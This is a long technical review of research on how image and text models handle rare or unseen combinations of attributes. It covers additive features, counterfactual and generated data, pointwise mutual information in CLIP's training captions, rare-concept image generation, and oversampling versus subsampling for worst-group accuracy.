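The network has never had a red triangle, but the table determines its features. Subtracting the blue circle from the red circle cancels "circle" and leaves red minus blue. Adding the blue triangle then cancels "blue":

$$(4,0)-(5,3)+(3,8)=(2,5).$$

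The route through green gives the same answer, since $(1,1)-(4,2)+(5,6)=(2,5)$. A classifier can therefore place red triangles correctly without any examples of them.

Uselis and colleagues prove more generally that two combinations per value are enough to build a linear classifier that is right on every unseen combination, provided the features are exactly additive and the $2n$ vectors span $2n-1$ dimensions. One of their datasets has 60 animals and 60 backgrounds, so 120 of the 3,600 combinations would be enough.

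In the proof, each training combination gives one equation, so there are $2n$ equations for $2n$ unknown vectors. The paper describes these equations as independent, but one is redundant, because adding the same vector to every colour vector and subtracting it from every shape vector leaves all the sums unchanged. The theorem still holds because the classifier depends only on the sums.

The training combinations must also link all the values together, as the diagonal pattern does. Suppose red and blue appear only as squares and circles, and green and yellow only as triangles and stars. Every value then has two combinations, but adding and subtracting these combinations cannot produce a red triangle.

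The theorem shows how useful additive features are, but not how to get them. Networks trained from scratch developed strongly additive features only when training covered more than 75% of the combinations, which left few to predict. Pretraining may be an easier way to get them. Uselis and colleagues tested several pretrained models, including CLIP, which learned from captioned images, and DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. They estimated the vectors from two combinations per value. On every dataset, the best model exceeded 90% accuracy on at least one attribute, but no model was accurate on everything.

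Pretrained models still benefited from coverage. When the researchers fitted small neural classifiers to a large DINO model's features for abstract shapes, accuracy on unseen combinations rose from 70% at 25% coverage to 95% at 93% coverage. In a follow-up, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) proved that, under standard training, a model can generalise to unseen combinations only if its features are additive and different attributes occupy perpendicular directions. They found this structure partly present in CLIP, DINO and SigLIP, and its degree correlated with accuracy on unseen combinations.

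### Coverage and repetition at a fixed budget

Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, compared variety with quantity more directly. They trained diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, to draw a requested shape in a requested colour. Four shapes and eight colours make 32 combinations, and the training sets covered 8, 16 or 24 of them. Each set had 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 images divided evenly among its combinations, so each combination had between 208 and 1,875 images. A program then checked the shape and colour of what the models drew.

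Training on more of the combinations consistently raised accuracy on the missing ones, even though each training combination then had fewer images. Adding images per combination without adding combinations did not consistently help. With 10,000 images spread over 24 combinations, the models drew all the missing combinations correctly.

A second experiment varied the numbers of shapes and colours and used about 15,000 images each time. The last column gives the percentage of missing combinations that the models drew with both attributes right.

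| Shapes × colours | Combinations in training | Colours per shape, on average | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 8 | 8 (25%) | 2 | 38.4 |
| 8 × 8 | 16 (25%) | 2 | 42.0 |
| 4 × 16 | 16 (25%) | 4 | 59.1 |
| 4 × 8 | 16 (50%) | 4 | 89.6 |
| 8 × 8 | 32 (50%) | 4 | 100 |
| 8 × 16 | 32 (25%) | 4 | 100 |
| 4 × 8 | 24 (75%) | 6 | 100 |

Five more settings, all with at least six colours per shape, also reached 100%.

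At 25% coverage, accuracy ranged from 38% to 100%, so coverage alone is a poor guide to accuracy. The number of colours per shape predicted accuracy better ($R^2=0.62$, against 0.49 for coverage), but the total number of combinations did about as well (0.60), and twelve settings are too few to tell which of the two is the better predictor.

The linking condition from the theorem offers another explanation. Linking four shapes and eight colours takes at least 11 combinations, and the worst setting has only 8. Each colour appears with a single shape, so the data don't determine whether "red" means a colour or a red circle. The 4 × 16 setting needs 19 combinations but has 16. The 8 × 8 setting with 42.0% has 16, one more than its minimum. All the settings above 85% have well over their minimum. Much of the benefit of coverage here may therefore come from having enough overlap to tell the attributes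 apart, rather than from variety as such. The weakest results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 38.4 points in the worst setting.

Sethi and colleagues found the same trend for most other pairs of attributes, although the total number of images in those tests grew along with coverage. The exception was shape paired with number of objects, where only 10.0% of the drawings had the right shapes at 75% coverage, mostly because objects touched and merged. Higher coverage also did little to help models draw values outside the training range. One model combined familiar sizes and positions almost perfectly but drew only 21.8% of larger sizes correctly.

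### Separating the attributes by design

How well a model handles a new combination also depends on how close that combination is to the training data. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues at IBM Research and ETH Zurich trained more than 5,000 image models for *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025). They fixed the amount of data and the number of combinations, and varied how many attributes each test image shared with its closest training image. Accuracy usually rose with the number of shared attributes. On two of the six datasets, most models scored close to 100% when every test image shared at least two attributes with a training image, but struggled when some shared only one. No model handled attribute values that were absent from training.

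Their alternative to collecting more combinations is to change the network. An ordinary network uses the same layers for every attribute, so what it learns about colour can affect its predictions of shape. The strictest fix is a separate network for each attribute, which increases the number of parameters by 300–600%. Attribute Invariant Networks are a compromise that increases it by 6.4–16%. Each attribute has its own first layer and final classifier, and all the attributes share the layers between. During training, an error in predicting colour changes the colour layers and the shared ones, but not the first layer for shape. The table gives percentage accuracy on new combinations for four of the datasets.

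| Network | MPI3D | I-RAVEN | Cars3D | CLEVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 41.6 | 11.3 | 33.9 | 24.7 |
| Attribute Invariant Network | 54.0 | 66.2 | 43.9 | 54.3 |
| Separate networks | 70.8 | 76.1 | 46.7 | 54.0 |

Attribute Invariant Networks gained 23.4 points on average across all six datasets, but they still got about half of the new combinations wrong on three of these four datasets. They also need a label for every relevant attribute of every training image. Separate layers don't remove the shortcut from the data, so if nearly all squares are red, the shape layers can still learn to respond to red. Camposampiero and colleagues acknowledge that the design encourages independence between attributes but doesn't guarantee it.

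### Whether the results apply to real photographs

One objection is that the controlled studies mostly use simple synthetic scenes. Their images usually show one object, and the researchers chose the attributes in advance. A photograph of a bird has too many attributes to list, most of them unnamed, so nobody can calculate what share of their combinations a dataset covers.

The MPI3D results partly address this, because in photographs too, adding combinations helped and adding images didn't. But those photographs show laboratory scenes whose attributes were varied systematically. The additive structure in CLIP and DINO is broader evidence, because those models were trained on ordinary images. There is less evidence for diffusion models. Sethi and colleagues repeated their single-attribute experiments with textured backgrounds, but not their comparison of coverage with repetition. Their models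 also generate images rather than classify them.

The studies' findings on pretraining also conflict. Uselis and colleagues found that pretrained models did better on new combinations than a network trained from scratch, while Camposampiero and colleagues found that they generally did worse. This may be because Uselis and colleagues kept the pretrained features fixed, while Camposampiero and colleagues fine-tuned them. Overall, there is good evidence that adding new combinations helps more than adding more examples of old ones, but thresholds such as 75% coverage or six colours per shape probably don't carry over to real datasets.

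### Making the missing combinations

If a combination is missing, someone has to collect or create examples of it. For text, a common method is counterfactual rewriting, which changes an example just enough to alter its label or one attribute. Early versions relied on human annotators. *CoBA* (2025) automates the rewriting with a language model and uses a set of human-written counterfactuals from 2020 as a baseline.

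*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) applies the method to sentence pairs like those in MultiNLI. A language model makes minimal edits to the first sentence to change its relation to the second, which stays the same. For example, "Two men are talking in the kitchen" followed by "Nobody is in the kitchen" is a contradiction with a negation word, a common pairing. Changing the first sentence to "The kitchen is empty" makes the pair an entailment with a negation word, MultiNLI's rarest group.

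Rewriting training examples with a language model can preserve accuracy better than mechanically swapping words. *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025) compared the two methods on short sentences about professions. The original model had an accuracy of 96.7% and a gap of 7.2 points between genders. Swapping the gendered words cut the gap to 0.7 points but lowered accuracy to 95.6%. Rewriting cut the gap to 1.9 points and raised accuracy to 99.1%. The dataset is so simple that these results are weak evidence about harder tasks.

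The new texts also need to differ from one another. In *The Synthetic Imputation Approach*, Timoneda (2025) used GPT-4o to write texts for rare classes, giving it a new draw of five real examples for each text to keep the results varied. When there were at least 75 real examples to draw from, classifiers trained on the mix of real and generated texts did as well as those trained on a full set of real texts.

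For images, *DDB* (2025) edits examples from the common groups. It uses a diffusion model to change the part that determines the label and keeps the rest, for example by turning a dark-haired man's hair blond. Generating whole images is harder, because the generator may lack the same combinations as the dataset. Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, found that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, often put waterbirds on water even when the prompt specified land. They therefore fine-tuned it on images from each group.

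### New examples compared with copies

There is a theoretical argument that synthetic examples can't beat weighting. *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid* (2026) makes it for rare classes. Suppose a class has $n_1$ real examples from a distribution $p$, and an engineer adds $m$ synthetic ones from a distribution $g$. The total is

$$n_1p+mg=(n_1+m)\,p+m\,(g-p).$$

The first term is what weighting the real examples would give, and the second is an error that is zero only if the generator matches the true distribution $p$. In practice, nobody has $p$. An engineer who repeats the photographs of waterbirds on land has only 56 of them, and a generator trained on millions of other images may represent such birds better than those 56 do.

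The experiments suggest that the answer depends on how many real examples there are. Basu and colleagues generated 5,000 images for each group, kept the best 75%, trained a ResNet-50 on them and refitted its last layer on the real data with balanced classes. They compared this with Group DRO and tested versions of the datasets in which 99.9% of the images had the common pairings. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. In UTKFace, a set of face images, the label is gender and the attribute is age.

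| Method | Waterbirds | Waterbirds, 99.9% | CelebA | CelebA, 99.9% | UTKFace | UTKFace, 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.7 | 29.0 | 47.8 | 31.7 | 74.3 | 31.0 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 23.5 | 88.9 | 27.2 | 81.6 | 30.5 |
| Images from fine-tuned generators | 88.1 | 84.2 | 84.1 | 81.8 | 76.0 | 60.5 |

At the usual skew, reweighting the real examples with Group DRO worked better than using generated images on all three datasets. At 99.9%, Group DRO had almost nothing to reweight and did slightly worse than ordinary training, while the generated images kept most of their benefit. Part of that advantage came from the generator's training data, which Group DRO did not have. On UTKFace, many of the generated images for the rare groups were irrelevant or unlike the dataset. Mixing real and generated images in a single training run lowered accuracy, probably because the two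 kinds of image look different.

*Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction* (2026) directly compared adding synthetic examples with repeating examples that a model had misclassified, and found no difference in accuracy. On LSAC, a dataset on law students, both methods raised accuracy for non-white students from 75.5% to 77.7% in a single run. Other results favour new examples. *Personalized Generative Models for Contextual Debiasing* (2026) reports that generating images for under-represented contexts worked better than methods that only change the training objective.

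*SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) also reports a large advantage, though it is much smaller when the competing method has group labels for validation. The *SAGE* method sorts the training images into clusters, generates extra images for the small clusters and then refits the last layer on a balanced set of generated images. It reached a worst-group accuracy of 85.7% on CelebA without any group labels. Just Train Twice, which repeats misclassified examples, reached 40.6% without group labels and 81.1% with them in the validation set. The Just Train Twice figures come from earlier papers rather than a matched experiment.

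Luo and colleagues then tested each part of the method separately. Adding the targeted images to the training set raised CelebA's worst-group accuracy only from 44.6% to 49.8%, while adding the same number of untargeted images left it at 44.1%. Refitting the last layer on balanced generated images, with no change to the training set, raised it to as much as 82.6%. Most of the method's gain on CelebA therefore comes from balancing the last layer, and the generated images matter mainly because they allow this without labelled examples of blond men.

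## Is the pairing the problem, or are the parts too rare?

CelebA has many men and many blond people, so the rarity of blond men in it does not come from rare parts. In data collected from the web, the effects of rare pairings and rare parts are harder to separate, because rare things also form rare combinations. A model that fails to recognise an accordion on a beach may have been trained on too few images of accordions on beaches, or too few images of accordions overall.

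The effort a remedy takes depends on whether rare parts or rare pairings cause the failures. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found 21,718 words that occur more than 10,000 times in the captions of LAION-400M. Fixing rare parts would mean finding more images for the scarcer of these words, whereas fixing rare pairings would mean considering about 236 million pairs, more than half the number of images in the collection.

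### Pointwise mutual information

To separate the two causes, researchers need a measure of how rare a pair is for its parts. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance. Suppose that $n_a$ of $N$ captions contain word $a$, $n_b$ contain word $b$, and $n_{ab}$ contain both. Then

$$\operatorname{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}=\log\frac{n_{ab}}{n_a n_b/N}.$$

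The denominator on the right is the expected number of captions containing both words if the words were unrelated. PMI is zero when the actual number equals the expected number, and negative when it is lower.

For example, suppose that 2 million of 400 million captions contain "piano" and 1 million contain "helmet". By chance, 5,000 captions would contain both. If only 50 do, the PMI is $\log(50/5{,}000)$, or −4.6. Now suppose that 50,000 captions contain "accordion" and 40,000 contain "ferret". By chance, 5 captions would contain both, so if 50 do, the PMI is $\log(50/5)$, or +2.3. Both pairs occur 50 times, but only "piano" and "helmet" occur together less often than the frequencies of the two words predict.

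Church and Hanks used the measure for word associations in 1990. High values usually indicate related meanings, as with "drink" and "coffee", an example from *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026). Rearranging the definition shows why PMI might also affect a classifier:

$$\log P(a\mid b)=\log P(a)+\operatorname{PMI}(a,b).$$

Finding $b$ in an image changes the log-probability of $a$ by the pair's PMI. The shortcut term that a perfect learner applies to men in CelebA is the difference between two PMIs, −1.99 for blond men and +0.14 for other men.

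### Accuracy rises with the association between objects

Qu and Xie tested whether PMI in the captions predicts CLIP's errors. CLIP has an image network and a text network, trained to give similar outputs for an image and its caption. It classifies an image by comparing it with a phrase for each possible class, such as "a photo of a broom", and picking the closest.

They selected 200,000 word pairs across the range of PMI, including some that never occurred together in LAION-400M. In each pair, one word named an ImageNet class and the other named something else an image could show. A language model wrote a caption with both words, and the image generator Flux turned it into a picture. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M then had to name the ImageNet class.

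The next table gives the correlation between PMI and accuracy, and the accuracy gap between the 5% of inputs with the highest PMI and the 5% with the lowest. LLaVA is an older open model that answers questions about images and uses CLIP to process the images.

| Test | Correlation | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, generated images, main pair | 0.97 | 14 |
| CLIP, generated images, average over all pairs in the caption | 0.99 | 18 |
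| CLIP, photographs with a pasted object | 0.75 | 10 |
| LLaVA, questions about text in images | 0.70 | 15 |
| LLaVA, open-ended questions | 0.62 | 15 |
| LLaVA, yes/no questions | 0.80 | 4 |

The correlation of 0.97 must refer to averages over many images with similar PMI, because individual right or wrong answers could not correlate with PMI so strongly. PMI therefore predicts CLIP's average accuracy on a type of pair very well, but it is a poor guide to whether CLIP will get any single image right. The 14-point gap is a relative drop of 30%, which implies accuracy of about 47% at the top of the PMI range and 33% at the bottom.

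Rare parts probably don't explain this gap. A pair can fall far below its expected count only if the expected count is large, which requires common words. The pairs with the lowest PMI therefore tend to combine familiar things, such as the muffin and rifle in one of Qu and Xie's examples.

The generated images are a bigger worry. If Flux draws unusual combinations badly, CLIP may fail because the picture is unclear. Qu and Xie thought the pictures looked realistic even for low-PMI pairs, but acknowledged that generators may handle uncommon prompts poorly. Captions are also an imperfect record of what images show. One of Qu and Xie's high-PMI examples pairs "chart" with the class "pot pie", presumably because so many captions mention pie charts.

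The test with pasted objects avoids the first problem. Qu and Xie pasted a picture of another object onto real ImageNet photographs, at a random position and at most 10% of the image's size. They chose objects with a range of PMI for each class, so differences between classes can't easily account for the result. The gap shrank but was still 10 points.

Larger models narrowed the gap only slightly. On the generated images, the gap was 14.8 points for the smallest of four CLIP models and 13.4 for the largest. LLaVA's gap on open-ended questions fell from 15.8 to 14.0 points when Qu and Xie replaced the smallest CLIP model inside it with the largest. They found a similar pattern in a LLaVA model built on OpenAI's original CLIP. That CLIP's training data is not public, so they used word counts from LAION-400M.

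They also tried to fix the problem by fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet for ten epochs with objects pasted into the training photographs. On new photographs with pasted objects, the gap fell from 10 points to 1. But on the generated images, PMI still predicted accuracy about as well as it did after fine-tuning on unedited photographs. Perhaps the model had learned to ignore small pasted objects, which doesn't help when both objects are part of the scene. Qu and Xie suggest only that the two sets may test different aspects of the model.

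### Retrieval works on unseen combinations

Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*. They tested CLIP on retrieval, where it has to find the photograph that matches a caption or the reverse, using photographs from two standard collections, Flickr-1K and COCO-5K.

The researchers searched each model's training data for 945 kinds of object, and counted an object as present only if the caption mentioned it and an image-tagging program detected it. A test example was novel if each of its objects appeared somewhere in training but no training example contained all of them. By this definition, 17–44% of the examples were novel when CLIP searched for photographs and 89–98% when it searched for captions. The second range is higher because photographs contain many background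 objects that captions mention inconsistently.

The score was the share of searches that put the right answer among the top ten results. When CLIP searched for photographs, it did about as well on novel combinations as on known ones. The difference was slightly larger when it searched for captions, but the scores were still high. These results held for models of different sizes and designs, trained on about 3 million to 400 million images.

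How often the single objects appeared in training did predict success. Wiedemer and colleagues summarised the objects in each example by the geometric mean of their frequencies:

$$f_{\text{avg}}=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} f(o_i)\right)^{1/n}.$$

If one object appears in a million training examples and another in 100, the geometric mean of their counts is 10,000, while the ordinary average is about 500,000. A single rare object therefore lowers the geometric mean a great deal. The chance of a correct retrieval rose steadily with the geometric mean, for both novel and known combinations, until it levelled off near 100% for the best models. Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that CLIP learns objects separately and can recombine them, and advise engineers to balance how often each object occurs.

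### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Qu and Xie | Wiedemer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Name one object while another is present | Match a photograph with a full caption |
| Measure of rarity | PMI of a pair of words | Whether all the objects ever occurred together, and how often each occurred |
| Evidence of an object in training | Caption | Caption and image tagger |
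| Test images | Generated, or photographs with a pasted object | Unedited photographs |
| Success | The right class ranks first | The right match is in the top ten |

The task is probably the most important difference. In retrieval, the caption mentions both objects, so CLIP can find a dog on a surfboard by adding the evidence for each, because few other photographs in the collection will contain both. In Qu and Xie's test, the class phrase mentions only one of the objects. The other can lead the model to a wrong class, or help it find the right one if the two often occur together. A model could have learned every object separately and still use such clues when the other evidence is inconclusive.

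*Where Compositionality Hides* (Anudeep and Poddar, 2026) shows how much CLIP depends on separate parts. It uses Winoground, a test that pairs two images with two captions that use the same words in different roles, such as who kisses whom. A standard CLIP model chose the right caption for both images in 31% of cases, compared with 25% for random guessing, and the right image for both captions in only 9%. Removing the captions' shared content from the image features raised the 9% score to 31% without changing any choice of caption. Retrieval can therefore succeed without any understanding of how the objects relate, and scores from the same features depend heavily on which comparisons a test makes.

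Which examples count as rare also depends on the measure. If two objects each appear in 1,000 of 3 million images, they would appear together in about 0.33 images by chance, so finding no image with both is not evidence that they occur together less often than chance. Many of Wiedemer and colleagues' novel combinations could be of this kind, especially since the share that was novel generally fell with larger training sets. A combination of three or more objects can also be new even if every pair in it appeared in training, a limitation they acknowledge.

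Real photographs also contain few pairs as odd as a muffin and a rifle. Qu and Xie measured the gap between the top and bottom 5% of the PMI range, so a comparison of all novel combinations with all known ones could easily miss an effect of that size. Generated images can explain only part of the disagreement, since the gap persisted on photographs with pasted objects.

The two results are therefore compatible. More images of a rare object should help CLIP recognise it in any combination, but appearing with an unexpected object can still make a familiar object harder to name. Neither study measured both effects on the same images, so the two studies don't show which effect is larger.

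### Drawing a hairy frog

Image generators provide another kind of evidence, because researchers can change how a model produces an image without retraining it. If the changed procedure produces a hairy frog, the model must already have been able to draw one.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Rare-to-Frequent*, do this by mixing in a more common prompt:

1. A language model finds the unusual combination in the prompt, such as "a hairy frog".
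2. It replaces the object with one that suits the attribute better, such as "a hairy animal".
3. It rates how much fine detail the attribute needs, on a scale from 1 to 5.
4. The image generator alternates between the two prompts while it removes noise. It does this for the first tenth of the steps if the attribute needs little detail, and for up to four-fifths if it needs a lot.
5. It finishes the image with the original prompt alone.

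They tested the method on RareBench, a set of 320 unusual prompts that they wrote with a language model's help. For properties such as "hairy", it raised Stable Diffusion 3.0's score from 49.4 to 89.4 out of 100 when GPT-4o judged the images, and from 66.9 to 86.3 when people did. Rewording the prompts to make them easier to draw raised GPT-4o's rating only to 64.4.

Park and colleagues use a simplified model to explain why this works. One axis represents the attribute (furry) and the other represents the object (frog or dog). The correct images of a furry frog are centred at (0, 0) with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, but the generator's estimate has a standard deviation of 20 along the attribute axis. Its estimate for a furry dog is accurate and centred at (0, 10). Combining the two estimates, with a weight of 0.8 for the frog and 0.2 for the dog, reduces the standard deviation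 along the attribute axis from 20 to about 2.2 but moves the centre 2 units towards the dog. The 2-Wasserstein distance from the correct distribution falls from 19 to about 2.3.

A shift like the one towards the dog also occurs in practice. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models*, found that Rare-to-Frequent prompting often distorts the object, as with "a horned pelican". At each step, their own method subtracts the model's noise prediction for "an octopus" from its prediction for "a hairy octopus" and amplifies the difference. It also uses an outline from a reference image to preserve the object's shape. On RareBench's property prompts, a language model scored the results at 93.0, compared with 80.0 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 alone. This is better evidence that the model had learned the attribute, because the method doesn't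 borrow it from a more common hairy animal.

Two other successors adjust the guidance during image generation. *ADAPT* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) uses the generator's attention scores to decide when to stop using the common prompt, which avoids the random variation in a language model's ratings. *RADIANCE* (Ni, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the unfinished image with reference pictures of the object and the attribute, then strengthens whichever is fading. The table gives average RareBench scores, as judged by GPT-4o.

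| Method | Stable Diffusion 3.0 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No added guidance | 61.5 | 75.9 |
| Rare-to-Frequent | 75.7 | 81.7 |
| ADAPT | 83.1 | not tested |
| RADIANCE | not tested | 84.7 |

The newer base model did as well without Rare-to-Frequent prompting as the older one did with it, so the failures partly reflect the generator's general quality.

Video models also tend to fall back on the common version of a scene. In *DCR*, Kang and Zwicker (2026) asked Mochi, an open video model, for a snowy beach and got a sunny one, much like its output for a tropical beach. Their method computes the difference between the guidance for the common scene and for the requested one, and removes the part of each update that points towards the common scene. Across 400 unusual prompts, the share of videos that reverted to the common version fell from 47% to 31%. No single cause explained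 the remaining failures. In about a quarter of those they examined, the correction was too weak, and in slightly more it also removed content that the two scenes shared.

These results suggest that generators can often produce each part separately but fail to combine them. They don't prove that the rarity of the pair is the cause, because none of these benchmarks' prompts were selected by PMI. Park and colleagues plotted image quality against rarity for "flower-patterned" animals, but they measured rarity by how often each animal appears in LAION-400M, which is the frequency of one part rather than the pair. Their results also strengthen the doubt about Qu and Xie's generated images, because a faster version of Flux averaged only 57.9 on RareBench, although those prompts describe stranger things than two objects in one scene.

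### The experiment that would settle it

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) came closest to a direct test in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* They trained CLIP models from scratch on photographs and several styles of drawing, but left out images of some classes in one style. The training data still included other images of those classes and images of other classes in that style. Accuracy on the withheld sketches was 28.1%, compared with 44.3% for models trained on sketches of those classes. For clip art, the figures were 27.6% and 36.6%. Leaving out the pairings therefore lowered accuracy even though the training data contained both parts.

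Part of the loss came from a shortcut. A model trained on sketches of only some of the possible answers can learn that a sketch always shows one of those answers. When Kempf and colleagues replaced these sketches with sketches of things that were not possible answers, accuracy on the withheld classes rose from 28.1% to 36.9%. That recovered more than half of the loss without any sketches of the withheld classes. But they didn't vary how common the classes were, so we can't tell from their results whether more images of the parts would have eliminated the loss.

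A decisive experiment would vary the rarity of the pairing and the rarity of its parts independently. It could train the same model on four versions of a dataset of 10 million captioned images in which people have checked where the target objects appear. The table shows how many images of the pair each version would contain.

| | Pair as common as chance predicts | Pair at 1% of that rate |
|---|---|---|
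| Each object in 100,000 images | 1,000 | 10 |
| Each object in 10,000 images | 10 | 0 |

For each image of the pair they removed, the researchers would add one image of each object alone and drop an unrelated image, which would keep the object counts and the total size fixed. They would repeat this for many pairs and test each model on real photographs in two ways. The model would have to name one object when it appears beside the other, and retrieve photographs of the pair from among photographs that contain only one of the two.

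Two of the versions contain 10 images of the pair. The one with 100,000 images of each object should do better if the frequency of the parts matters more, and the one with 10,000 should do better if association matters more. If accuracy in the top row is nearly the same in both columns, balancing single objects is enough once they are common. A large difference would mean that engineers have to balance the pairs as well.

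## When does oversampling raise accuracy on rare pairings, and when does it lower it?

Oversampling is the easiest way to balance pairings and not just single attributes, but published results conflict on whether it helps. Idrissi and colleagues found that it beat ordinary training on all four standard datasets, while LaBonte and colleagues found that it can end up no better than leaving the data alone. Most of the conflict comes from how long the networks trained. The rest depends on where the rare group sits and which examples it contains.

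### Training to completion

LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks with standard settings. They used ConvNeXt-V2 Base, an image network with 88 million parameters, for Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT for the two text datasets. They trained without early stopping, for 100 epochs on Waterbirds and 20 on the other datasets. Training on CelebA took about three times as many steps as usual.

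They compared ordinary training with oversampling, upweighting and subsampling, balancing only the classes in each case. MultiNLI's classes are already balanced, so the comparison covers the other three datasets. On CelebA and CivilComments, oversampling and upweighting helped early in training, but worst-group accuracy then collapsed, and by the end neither method did better than ordinary training. The same thing happened on CelebA with two other families of image network.

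This explains why worst-group accuracy fell sharply in the research group's 2023 experiments, which used class oversampling. It also casts doubt on methods such as Just Train Twice, which assume that worst-group accuracy rises during training.

### Overfitting or fading weights

LaBonte and colleagues believe that the network overfits to the rare group inside the rare class, which on CelebA is blond men. Class oversampling draws each image of a blond man about 67 times in 20 epochs, compared with 20 times in ordinary training.

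The other datasets don't fit this explanation so well. Over 100 epochs on Waterbirds, the sampler draws each of the 56 waterbirds on land about 215 times, yet accuracy did not collapse. Accuracy did collapse on CivilComments, even though the smaller toxic group has 12,731 comments and the sampler draws each one only about 88 times.

The collapses do follow the ratio of the common class to the rare one, which is 3.3 on Waterbirds, 5.7 on CelebA and 7.8 on CivilComments. This suggests a second possible cause. Class balancing helps blond men largely by making the network more likely to answer "blond", and by the maximum-margin argument that effect fades once the network fits all its training data. Accuracy should then fall back to the level of ordinary training, and these runs ended roughly there. Balancing raises accuracy more when the classes are more imbalanced, so more can be lost when the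 effect fades. Three datasets can't separate the two causes, and both may contribute. Hill and colleagues could repair a collapsed CelebA network by refitting its last layer, so its features seem to survive the collapse.

### Where the rare group sits

Class subsampling, which repeats no examples, gave the highest final worst-group accuracy on CelebA (74.1%) but by far the lowest on Waterbirds. The number of examples in each group explains much of the difference.

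| Group | Full training set | After class subsampling |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA: non-blond women | 71,629 | 12,550 |
| CelebA: non-blond men | 66,874 | 11,717 |
| CelebA: blond women | 22,880 | 22,880 |
| CelebA: blond men | 1,387 | 1,387 |
| Waterbirds: landbirds on land | 3,498 | 1,057 |
| Waterbirds: landbirds on water | 184 | 56 |
| Waterbirds: waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 1,057 |
| Waterbirds: waterbirds on land | 56 | 56 |

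CelebA's only small group, blond men, belongs to the rare class, so subsampling keeps all of them and raises their share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%. Waterbirds also has a small group in the common class. It has 3,682 landbirds and 1,113 waterbirds, so balancing the classes cuts the landbirds by a factor of 3.31 and deletes 128 of the 184 landbirds on water.

Class oversampling did much better than subsampling, although both give landbirds on water 2.5% of the draws. Under both methods, waterbirds outnumber landbirds in water scenes by 19 to 1, compared with 5.7 to 1 in the original data. The methods differ in the number of distinct photographs of landbirds on water, 184 with oversampling and 56 with subsampling. LaBonte and colleagues attribute the harm from subsampling to this group's reduced proportion, but oversampling reduces it by the same amount.

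Even 56 photographs of a rare pairing can be enough for a model to learn it if some photographs of the common pairings are removed. Hill and colleagues found that group subsampling works well on Waterbirds, although it keeps no more landbirds on water than class subsampling does and removes about 1,000 more photographs from each of the common groups.

Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*. They made subsets of Waterbirds that were as evenly split between groups as possible without repeating photographs, and trained on each for the same number of steps. Worst-group accuracy was 89.0% with at most 10% of the photographs, 83.3% with 40% and 77.6% with 60%. All the subsets contained the same 56 waterbirds on land, and nearly all the photographs added in the larger subsets showed birds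 on their matching backgrounds.

Class subsampling may help on CelebA only in long training runs. When Idrissi and colleagues tuned the stopping time, subsampling did no better on that dataset than ordinary training.

### Mixture balancing

LaBonte and colleagues propose a compromise called mixture balancing. It randomly discards examples from the common class until the classes reach a chosen ratio, such as 3:1, then oversamples the rare class to balance the batches. The method is equivalent to plain subsampling at a ratio of 1:1 and to plain oversampling at the dataset's original ratio.

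On Waterbirds the best ratio was 2:1. This keeps about 111 landbirds on water, twice as many as subsampling, and draws each waterbird 1.5 times per epoch instead of 2.2. Worst-group accuracy averaged 81.1% over three runs, against 79.9% for oversampling, which is a small lead for so few runs. On CivilComments a 3:1 ratio drew each toxic comment twice per epoch instead of 4.4 times and reached 77.6%, the best result of any method. On CelebA subsampling was still the best method, although the mixture greatly reduced the collapse.

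Discarding data is essential to the method. LaBonte and colleagues also tried keeping all the data and drawing the classes in a 2:1 ratio, which repeats the rare class less often. This did worse because the batches were no longer balanced.

### Model size and what class balancing leaves behind

The balancing method also determines whether a larger network helps. LaBonte and colleagues tested six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2 and five of BERT, from 3.4 million to 109 million parameters. With a suitable method for each dataset, larger networks generally had higher worst-group accuracy. The gain was up to 12 points among networks that fitted all their training data and up to 40 points among those that did not. Without balancing, or with the wrong method, increasing the network's size either made no difference or lowered worst-group accuracy. The drop was clearest on CivilComments, where they warn that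 the wrong method can make a large model's worst-group accuracy collapse.

Sagawa and colleagues found in 2020 that wider networks did worse on rare groups, but they trained small networks from scratch and upweighted the rare examples. Their large networks did well after subsampling, so the two studies agree more than their main results suggest. The newer result does not always hold either. For ResNets on CelebA, class balancing raised accuracy at every size, but larger networks did no better than smaller ones.

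Balancing the classes also leaves a difference between groups in the network's features. LaBonte and colleagues computed each group's covariance matrix and took its largest eigenvalue $\lambda_1$, which is the variance in the direction where the group's features vary most. For each class $y$, they then compared the smaller group with the larger:

$$\rho^{(y)}=\frac{\lambda_1(\text{smaller group})}{\lambda_1(\text{larger group})}.$$

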